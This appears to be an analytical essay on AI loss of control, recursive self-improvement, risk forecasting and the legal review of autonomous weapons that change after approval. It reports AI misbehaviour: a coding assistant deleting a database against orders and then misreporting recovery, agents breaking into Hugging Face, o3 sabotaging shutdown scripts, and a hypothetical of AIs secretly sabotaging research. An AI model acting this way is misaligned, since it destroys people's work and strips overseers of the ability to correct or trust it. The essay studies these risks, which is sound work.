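Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model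 over safety concerns*, he called six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The two figures can both be right, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay and other companies keep working. The delay may still be worthwhile if the security work wouldn't have happened without it, but it doesn't give the rest of the world much more time.

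The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day rule was far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 90 days would add almost a year and a half. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After the second essay, he thought that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison.

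Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would mostly change who led, and that it would be hard to verify that others were complying because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

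Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's own delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides for itself where safety work ends and capability work begins, a distinction the 14-day rule depends on. Anthropic had listed the delay as a risk to investors in its October stock-market filing before announcing it as a safety measure.

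By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that the plan gave officials a kill switch without any check on them and would let the largest companies write rules that keep smaller rivals out, according to Freedom Bunker.

Evaluators inside the companies could answer the complaint about checking if they can see enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised the commitment but thought the companies were already falling short of full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that compulsory risk reports would restrain a company that set out to game them, unless someone independent could judge a report inadequate and act on that judgment.

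## Loss of control: definitions and the argument for the risk

Anyone with the power to reject a company's risk report would need to know what the company is supposed to prevent. Often that is loss of control, but analysts use the term for anything from a chatbot bypassing a content filter to human extinction. An AI policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how outsiders could detect such events, called the term "poorly defined to date".

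### Five definitions

The broadest definition in official use is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it as covering risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with self-improvement among the possible causes. The definition's scope depends heavily on how one reads "reliably", because on a strict reading nobody can reliably direct any current model.

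The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control much more strictly. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a disaster counts if people can end it only at extreme cost. The 2026 definition includes such disasters.

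Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) had pointed out this ambiguity a few months earlier in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report for Apollo Research that replaces the single threshold with three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction. They draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a US government threshold for events of national importance.

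To place real scenarios on this scale, the paper reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, so none of the 12 was minor enough to count as a deviation. The scale is supposed to measure severity and persistence separately, but the paper used the same cost estimate for both, so its chart can't distinguish a brief catastrophe from a milder harm that never ends.

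Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, for the people who would have to respond to such incidents. They define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Unlike the Safety Report's definition, theirs doesn't require recovery to be difficult.

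*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a system that has strayed so far from its authorised bounds that its operator can no longer prevent or limit unwanted outcomes, or return it to a safe state. The paper separates losing control *of* AI, when a system gets around its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people hand over decisions until they can't take them back. It compares the second to Soviet citizens gradually giving up property and free speech to the party.

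### Fast or slow, permanent or not

A loss of control can be sudden or gradual, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces a separate chain of events for each. In a sudden catastrophe, harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and then recovery fails too. In the gradual case, authority passes to AI systems, people's influence gradually declines, and then people lose the means to restore it. Delegating authority to an AI system isn't a loss of control as long as people can still replace the system or change the arrangement.

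A loss of control can also be permanent without killing everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates emergencies where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and notes that people might survive the second kind but be marginalised indefinitely. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report, so this outcome doesn't fit naturally on their scale.

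Loss of control also does not require an AI to resist people. The Safety Report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It mentions passive loss, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI, only in a footnote. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption would make people lose control even if AI did not gain it. For example, AI systems might throw a country's electricity supply into such chaos that neither people nor AI controlled it.

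### Three test cases

In the first of three cases, an AI coding assistant deleted a live company database in 2025 after being told repeatedly to change nothing. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it then generated over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the data could not be restored, which delayed the recovery. In the second case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the third case, which is hypothetical, a laboratory has let AI systems choose its experiments and train their own successors for two years. Staff can switch the systems off, but the company would fail without them, and nobody on staff understands the work well enough to change its direction.

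| Definition | Deleted database | Hugging Face break-in | Dependent laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Probably, since staff can stop the systems but not direct them |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | Only if taking back control would be extremely costly |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation, unless losses reached about $1.4 billion | Not covered |
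| Somani and colleagues | Unclear, since the harm was limited | Probably | Not until something goes wrong |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Warning sign | Warning sign | Loss of control *to* AI |

Stix and colleagues found that the deleted database fits the EU definition but not the Safety Report's. The other verdicts follow from the wording of each definition, and some are debatable. The break-in is hard to classify under all five definitions because OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time. It didn't because its staff didn't know what the agents were doing. The ability to shut agents down doesn't help much if nobody knows it is needed, and RAND's emphasis on oversight captures this best.

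The two definitions can give different impressions of the risk, and neither impression is a good guide to whether a severe loss of control will occur. Under the EU wording, loss of control has already happened many times and people recovered, which might make the risk look mild. The risk might instead look speculative under the Safety Report's wording, because loss of control in that sense has never happened.

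### The argument in five premises

The case that recursive self-improvement could lead to a severe loss of control has five premises:

1. An AI system can improve itself or build a better successor.
2. It will do so, or people will make it do so.
3. New versions arrive faster than people can find and correct their faults.
4. The goals that people intended don't reliably survive the process.
5. Once a misaligned system is capable enough, people can't correct it.

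Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. A brilliant discovery by an AI system, for example, supports the first premise but is almost no evidence for the fourth.

Physical limits are the usual objection to the first premise. Arifette and Dabert, two students writing for a university hackathon, list constraints on chips, energy and hardware design, and expect intelligence to approach a ceiling. There must be a ceiling somewhere, but people could lose control of a system that is still well below it. The objection therefore depends on where the ceiling is, which they don't estimate.

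Conitzer notes that although AI systems can clearly carry out the steps of training a model, this doesn't show that one can design a successor much more capable than itself. But he suggests that, because scale matters so much, a system might need only a few algorithmic improvements to train a larger and more powerful model. It might also find good ideas just by trying many things, as human researchers sometimes do.

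### Would an AI want a better successor?

The second premise usually rests on Omohundro's argument that a more capable version of an AI would better serve almost any goal the AI has. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the standard reasons for people to fear advanced AI, and argues that an AI would have the same reasons to fear its successor.

Suppose training rewards an AI for making paperclips. It makes them all by bending metal wire, so it ends up caring about bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and ends up caring about casting. The successor scores higher on the reward, but it will use up metal that the first AI wants to bend, so the first AI would do better not to build it.

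Copying the reward formula doesn't solve this problem, because the goals a system learned are spread across its weights, and the system may be no better than people at reading them there. Exact copies could also become competitors if each one cares about the metal that it bends itself. Salib thought faster hardware would be a safer route, but an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, and people would probably notice the construction.

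Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the danger, improve itself, and align a successor. Salib considered all six possible orders and thought the one given here by far the most likely, because almost anyone can understand the danger, few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that followed this order would pause at roughly human ability until it could align its successor. If an AI could align a successor before it could improve itself, it would never need to pause. But that would probably mean alignment is fairly easy, in which case people should be able to solve it too.

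The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips may decline to develop a system that is good at acquiring power, because it would then face the same control problem that people face. According to Salib, the model needs two strong assumptions: that the AI can improve itself only by making narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it can't solve alignment. If it could solve alignment, it would have no reason to avoid building such systems.

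The best reply to both is that the AI may not get to decide. In 2026, company staff assign the research and AI agents do it. Salib acknowledged that people might push AI past human ability whether or not it chose to improve, and he predicted a plateau only if AIs get their way. Progress at Anthropic has instead sped up. This doesn't refute him, but it suggests that the reluctance he described, if it exists, isn't slowing that progress.

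In his optimistic scenario, reluctant AIs cooperate to corrupt research data, add bugs to code and damage hardware so that people can't build better AIs. That might prevent a more dangerous system, but people whose AI secretly sabotages their research have lost control of it under most of the definitions above.

### Pace, goals and late correction

Sienicki and Sienicki express the third premise as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to govern them:

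$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

If the first term grows faster than the second, the gap widens. This doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safety margin may have been large to begin with. A gap that stays the same may also already be too wide. No common unit exists for the two terms, so the formula is only a way to organise the question.

A more practical comparison is between the time it takes to find a fault and the time until the next version. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first note on the agents' message board and the alert that revealed the cause. If a company built a new version every two months, a similar fault could reach the next version before anyone noticed it. People set the schedule, so they can prevent this by delaying the next version, as long as they are willing to wait and can tell when they need to. Anthropic, for instance, delayed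 training its next model to work on security.

Experiments support the fourth premise, since agents have lost safeguards while learning from harmless tasks. The premise also doesn't depend on redesign going wrong, because a system can learn the wrong goal to begin with. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

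Arifette and Dabert object that AI systems have become easier to control as they have become smarter. In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages within hours of its release, while the far more capable ChatGPT is much harder to manipulate. This counts against the idea that intelligence automatically makes a system unruly. But it mostly shows how models treat ordinary users, and a model that is polite to customers may still cheat on a long task. Arifette and Dabert also mention the hope that a sufficiently rational system would work out good values for itself. If that is true, the fourth premise matters much less, but nobody has shown how it would happen.

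On the fifth premise, the Safety Report found in February 2026 that systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, which are to hide their behaviour, carry out long plans, and keep running while people try to stop them, all in combination and outside the laboratory. Agents have since become better at long tasks, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still judged in August that systems were not capable enough for loss of control.

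Some components of loss of control have been observed separately. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials so that it could continue a task. Clearer instructions that shutdown takes priority reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model. Interfering with a script in a sandbox is much easier than preventing a determined company or government from turning a system off. The argument for the fifth premise is therefore about future systems, and waiting for direct evidence could mean waiting until it is too late.

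### Research without a single agent

The fifth premise also assumes that there is a particular system to correct. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, rejected this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected many specialised services to automate AI research. One might propose designs, another train models and a third test them, each stopping after a bounded task. AI technology could improve itself in this way, even very quickly, without any single agent that improves itself or has a long-term goal to protect.

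If Drexler is right, the first three premises could be true, but the last two would be much weaker. No successor would be plotting to survive, and people could replace a faulty service like any other software.

But companies want systems that can finish long jobs without supervision, and by 2026 they were using agents widely for research. Separation may also be hard to maintain, as the message board at OpenAI showed. Even a research system without an overall goal could become too complicated for people to direct, as in the imaginary laboratory. The arrangement Drexler describes would make active resistance less likely, but it would help less against gradual abdication.

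### Why developers might go ahead anyway

People could break the argument at its second or third premise by refusing to start recursive self-improvement. Conitzer used a simple game to examine why two parties might start anyway. Each player, such as a company or a country, decides whether to start a process. Starting is worth 1 to that player and nothing to the other, but each process started does expected damage *r* to both players alike.

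If the damage from two processes adds up, starting changes your own pay-off by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does, so starting is the better choice if *r* is below 1. If both players start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is above 1/2, this is worse than the zero each would get if both refrained. The last row of the table instead covers the case where two processes are no more dangerous than one. This might be true if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and we don't know which.

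| Damage *r* | Does damage add up? | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

At *r* = 1/4, both players start and both are better off. At *r* = 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but when both start they get −1/2 each instead of the zero they would get if neither did. At *r* = 3/2, with damage adding up, starting hurts a player more than it helps, so neither should start even if the other does.

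The last row is a Stag Hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. If the other player refrains, your best choice is to refrain too. But if the other player starts, you suffer the damage anyway, so you may as well collect the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one is going to light them, the other might as well too. He thought people could drift into this situation by habit, because the candles used to be small.

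He suspected that the damage from separate processes partly adds up. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, for example, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2. An agreement needs enforcement in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side gains by cheating. In a Stag Hunt, reliable inspection may be enough, because each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so.

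The game assumes that both players agree on *r*, and the Stag Hunt becomes much worse if they disagree. A company that believes *r* is 1/4 will start regardless. A rival that believes *r* is 3/2 then expects to lose 3/2 by refraining and 1/2 by starting, so one optimistic company can lead both to start. Military rivalry would give them more reason to go ahead. Real decisions rarely come down to a single button, though Conitzer points out that people could create one by agreeing on a clear red line.

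### What people think would follow

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the non-profit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start the process. Suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He came to think the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out, but he distinguished three levels of outcome if it took off.

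At the first level, AI is a much stronger version of what exists today. It easily hacks systems and proves theorems but reaches the physical world only through existing connections, so better cybersecurity would help a great deal. At the second, it runs factories and robots and perhaps builds more of them, but people can still follow its reasoning. At the third, they can't. Conitzer compares asking people for their opinion at that point to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

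A safeguard that works at one level may be useless at another. Reading a system's reasoning could catch a bad plan at the second level, but not at the third, where nobody would understand it. Conitzer couldn't see how to argue that the second level is likely but the third is not. By his reading, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* does not predict the third level, and perhaps not even the second, since it predicts that things like drug trials and elections will still set the pace of change for most people.

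### Putting a number on the risk

Estimates of the chance that AI takes over run from under 1% to over 99%, according to EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*. The five premises help explain the spread, because small disagreements about each one compound into large disagreements about the conclusion. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 95% each it is 77%, and at 50% each it is 3%. This calculation leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as people deliberately releasing a highly agentic system, which the Singapore Consensus mentions.

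Expert surveys don't settle how likely loss of control is. Salib cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that failure to control AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to a fringe, but weak evidence that 10% is the right number, because the researchers have no record of past cases to learn from.

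EleutherAI, a research group, built a model to replace such intuitions with quantities people can argue about separately. It divides AI labour into a cooperative part and an uncooperative part. People and cooperative AI produce more cooperative AI, accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, and improve the monitoring that detects it. Uncooperative AI produces more of itself and gets better at hiding. In the central scenario, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes to the inputs lead to a full takeover. Several of those inputs are very uncertain, so the 25% shouldn't be read as a forecast. The model is more useful for showing which inputs matter, such as how well uncooperative systems can spread without human help.

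Several analysts decline to give a probability. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the risk but has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. They assessed 19 studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and rated six of them weakly plausible, including strategic deception and reward hacking. The evidence on autonomous replication was conflicting. The evidence on situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise a test, was slightly negative on balance, partly because researchers couldn't separate self-knowledge from memorised text.

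None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results carry over to real use. For the most dangerous abilities, this weakness may be unavoidable, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape would be dangerous to run. Better experiments may therefore never produce the kind of evidence people expect for other risks.

Stix and colleagues also give no number, but argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They think competition will give AI systems more access and authority until a single failure could cause such a threat, and that ordinary malfunctions would remain possible even if alignment were solved. Their argument that a threat will eventually arise is persuasive, but it doesn't establish when. For example, a 1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a century, but to less than 5% over four years. Their practical advice, which doesn't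 depend on the timing, is that developers should treat AI research as a high-stakes use and give each system only the tools and permissions its task requires.

### Watching for warning signs

Since nobody can calculate the probability of loss of control, some analysts suggest watching for signs that it is rising. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that generalise wrongly, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. An indicator is something that might happen, and an *indication* is a documented case of it. The researchers found indications of all seven, many in laboratory experiments.

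Their warning scale runs from 0, with no signs anywhere, to 5, when control mechanisms have failed and harm is spreading. At level 1, signs appear only in research settings. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 includes consistent patterns across several incidents. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm. The scale also marks a threshold beyond which people can return systems to a safe state only by destructive means. The think tank takes no position on the current level.

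The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it would be to choose a level. The agents were taking a test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into a real company, which suggests a higher one. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, separates individual unsanctioned acts in controlled settings from loss of control proper. This distinction makes sense for laboratory results, but the break-in crossed the boundary between the two.

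Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat self-improvement as a future form of drift, which people would detect through unlogged changes to a model or unexpected retraining. These would be good signs of a system secretly changing itself, but companies are pursuing self-improvement openly, with approved budgets and full logs, so the signs might never appear. A better measure might be how much of the work on each successor people could still explain or redo without the AI's help.

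EleutherAI suggests another measurement, in which developers keep old models and retest them with newer tools. Suppose an audit finds 40 kinds of misbehaviour in a model, and a better audit a year later finds 60 in the same model. The first audit missed at least a third of the 60, which gives a rough idea of how much today's audits miss. If later audits stop finding anything new, that is reassuring, though they would still miss any fault that no tool can detect.

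Warning signs help only if people have decided in advance how to respond to them. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which signs matter most, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers first agree on a definition, and that developers set rules for escalation and practise using them.

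## Weapons that learn or change after approval

Armies are ahead of AI companies in one respect, because many of them must check a new weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a legal review.

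Legal review works better for a rifle, which will do much the same in ten years as it does today, than for software. An autonomous weapon system, which identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator intervening in those tasks, may depend on a trained model that its makers can replace in minutes. Once they replace it, the lawyers' opinion covers only the earlier version of the weapon.

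### Four ways a weapon can change

| Weapon | What changes after approval | Known to exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed software | Nothing, until someone installs an update | Yes, for decades |
| Retrained between missions | People train its model on new data and reload it | Very probably, though armies publish little |
| Learns during a mission | The weapon alters its own model while operating | No publicly confirmed case of one that learns new kinds of target |
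| Updated by an AI system | An AI system designs the changes | Prospective |

Autonomous weapons that never change have existed for a long time. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations counts the anti-personnel mine as an autonomous weapon because it explodes whenever someone steps on it, according to Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*.

Retraining between missions is harder to document, but developers routinely update image recognisers this way, and the data for it exist. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, had gathered about two million hours of footage, which its founder saw as material for training AI.

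Outsiders disagree about how many weapons already attack without a person's approval. In November 2026, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (WGCU, 2026) reported that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. That month, Arab News cited analysts who thought that Russia had used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and the United States had used them in Iran, though not widely. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. Finding out from outside whether a weapon's model had changed since the previous week would be even harder.

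Learning during a mission is partly a matter of degree. Many ordinary video trackers keep updating their record of what the object they follow looks like, since a truck looks different from behind. A tracker that couldn't do this would be more likely to lose the truck and drift onto something else, so banning all learning in flight would be odd. This reasoning doesn't extend to a weapon that learns to treat new kinds of objects, such as buses, as targets.

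Retraining a recogniser by a fixed procedure is not recursive self-improvement as Pu and colleagues define it, but it could be if an AI system designed the updates.

### Predictable in what sense?

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguished several meanings of "predictable" as applied to military AI systems. People may mean that a system performs in use as well as it did in tests, that they can foresee its individual actions, or that they can foresee the effects of using it. A system can be highly predictable in one sense but not in another. A mine's mechanism, for example, is almost perfectly predictable, but the person who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when.

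Holland Michel describes understandability as how well a given person can understand a given system. An engineer may understand a recogniser that is opaque to the soldier who launches the weapon. The soldier can still learn from experience to predict how the recogniser will behave, for example by noticing that it performs badly in fog, without knowing why.

That kind of knowledge is valuable but easily becomes outdated. If engineers retrain the recogniser, it may work well in fog and badly in snow. An experienced operator could then be more dangerous than a novice, because they trust habits that no longer apply. If a weapon learns during a mission, even experience from earlier that day could be out of date.

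### Meaningful human control

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, popularised the demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over attacks. The phrase caught on partly because it left open what makes control meaningful. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely, using two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

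The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander wants to spare ambulances, the weapon's behaviour should change when an ambulance appears. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for the result.

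Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person to watch the weapon constantly, but pressing a launch button doesn't satisfy them if the person has no idea what the weapon will attack. An update can violate the tracking condition even if the commander's orders stay the same. It can violate the tracing condition when the engineer knows about the new data, the reviewer knows the old version and the commander knows the mission, but nobody knows all three. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is more useful for diagnosing these failures than for measuring them, because it sets no threshold below which control stops being meaningful.

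Governments do not even agree on the word "control". *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that during talks in March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and many delegations objected. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide its form.

### What the UN drafts require

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that states have used to restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Diplomats call its group of government experts the GGE on LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft of possible rules. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, four provisions bear most directly on weapons that change:

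- It is prohibited to use a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in attack, as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.
- States should limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
- States should ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".
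- States should review any modification with a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

The prohibition concerns effects, so a commander doesn't need to understand every weight in a neural network. It also depends on circumstances, so the same weapon might be lawful against warships on the open sea and unlawful in a town. An update could make the weapon unlawful in more places without making it unlawful everywhere.

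Limits on time and area reduce harm even if the recogniser gets worse. A drone limited to 20 minutes over an empty training ground can't do much harm, whatever it has learned. The draft also provides for timely deactivation or mechanisms such as self-destruction, which matter when jamming blocks any radio order to stop.

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants in a January consultation were uneasy about the word "significantly" because it would let a system make small changes to its mission parameters. Without some qualifier, though, the rule might prohibit a drone from changing course around a storm. Including one means that somebody has to decide which changes count, and many small changes can add up to a large one. A few participants also wanted the text to specify that modifying an AI system must lead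 to new training and technical support for its users.

By September the dispute was over the word "substantial" in the paragraph on legal reviews. Mexico shared the concern of Belgium and others about the word, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript. The next day In den Bosch replaced such wording with "material" throughout, because "substantially" carried "unhelpful ambiguity", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The new word isn't obviously clearer. Lawyers often call a change material if it would have affected somebody's decision. That suggests asking whether the reviewers would have decided differently, or attached other conditions, if they had seen the new version. Applying this test may take most of a new review.

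The adjective may matter less than how broadly people set the parameters. On the last day, Turkey recorded its understanding that the clause still allows autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised, including navigation and self-protection, according to a United Nations transcript. If a commander authorises attacks on "military vehicles in this province", a weapon can greatly change what it classifies as a military vehicle without modifying the order.

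The July 2026 draft still required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The final report, which the experts adopted on 4 September, does not mention these four properties, design or development. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. Omitting "development" matters particularly for weapons that use machine learning, because choices about training data shape what a model will attack long before anyone uses it.

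Something similar to understandability remains. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a later meeting that the agreed measures depend on people being able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Humanitarian law also covers some of what the experts deleted, since a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do can hardly keep its effects away from civilians.

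### When is an updated weapon a new weapon?

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but doesn't define the word. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews includes weapons that are modified after passing a review. Read literally, this would cover every software patch, including one that corrects a clock. The UN draft calls for a review only when a modification significantly affects targeting or the weapon's effects.

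Reviewers would do better to judge an update by whether it could change what the weapon attacks, how often it makes mistakes, or where people can lawfully use it than by how much code it changes. Retraining may alter every weight in a model without changing the program that runs it, and a one-line change to a threshold could double the number of attacks.

An update can also turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one. Before the experts adopted their description of these weapons, the chair, In den Bosch, recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Suppose a pilot flies a drone by video link, and an overnight update lets the drone choose among the vehicles it sees and attack one if jamming cuts the link. Under this reading, the drone has become an autonomous weapon even if no commander plans to use the new function. It might not count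 as one if the pilot had already picked out a particular formation, because the chair distinguished between targets that personnel choose themselves and a category of targets from which the system chooses.

It is also not always clear which machines the review should cover. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that the final report describes a weapon and technological components "operating together". In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that checks it may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. Sari thinks assets that merely feed into the targeting process might then need legal review, though it isn't clear that the experts intended this. By the same reasoning, reviewers might have to examine the server that retrains a drone's model.

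States that have not joined Additional Protocol I are not bound by Article 36 itself. Turkey, one of these states, put on record that each state would conduct the legal reviews mentioned in the report according to its own obligations.

### A drone retrained every night

Suppose an army uses drones that attack military vehicles within a set area without human approval. Each evening, engineers train the drones' target-recognition software on the day's footage, run an automatic test, and load the new version before dawn. An ordinary test like this can miss a change that matters.

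The test has 8,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, 100 of them buses. The approved recogniser mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for military ones, whatever their type, so it makes about 40 mistakes. The army allows a new version at most 56, or 0.7%.

One day, the enemy moves troops by bus. The engineers correctly label those buses as targets and retrain the recogniser. It now mistakes 10% of civilian buses for military vehicles but does as well as before on everything else. On the test, it makes about 10 mistakes on buses and 40 on other vehicles, an error rate of about 0.62%, so it passes. If the army drew fresh test pictures each night, the old recogniser would do that badly by chance about one night in 14, so the result wouldn't look unusual.

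The new version would do worse on the road than the test suggests, because buses are more common there. Of 200 civilian vehicles that the drones see in a day, perhaps ten are buses, each of which may carry 40 people. The old version would misidentify one vehicle on average and the new one about two. The error rate rose by a quarter on the test, but errors in the field would nearly double.

It is hard to apply the December draft to this update. The recogniser didn't learn in real time, and people started the training, so the clause on mission parameters probably doesn't apply. The clause on modifications applies if the update significantly affects targeting. The effect looks small across all civilian vehicles, but the error rate for buses has risen twentyfold. Whether the army must review the weapon again therefore depends on how finely the test divides vehicles into categories.

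The army could set a separate limit for buses, which would catch this fault at once, but only if someone thought of buses beforehand. It could also compare each new version with the one originally approved, and keep the test pictures away from the engineers who train the model. Commanders would need to know which version each drone carried. If someone noticed the fault, reloading the old model wouldn't be enough, because the bus labels would still be in the training data.

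Training labels are another weak point. If the system counts every vehicle it attacks as a confirmed target, each bus it attacks by mistake becomes a training example that favours attacking buses. As with other models that train on their own outputs, the solution is an independent check of what was there. In war, that check may be slow or impossible if nobody can reach the wreck.

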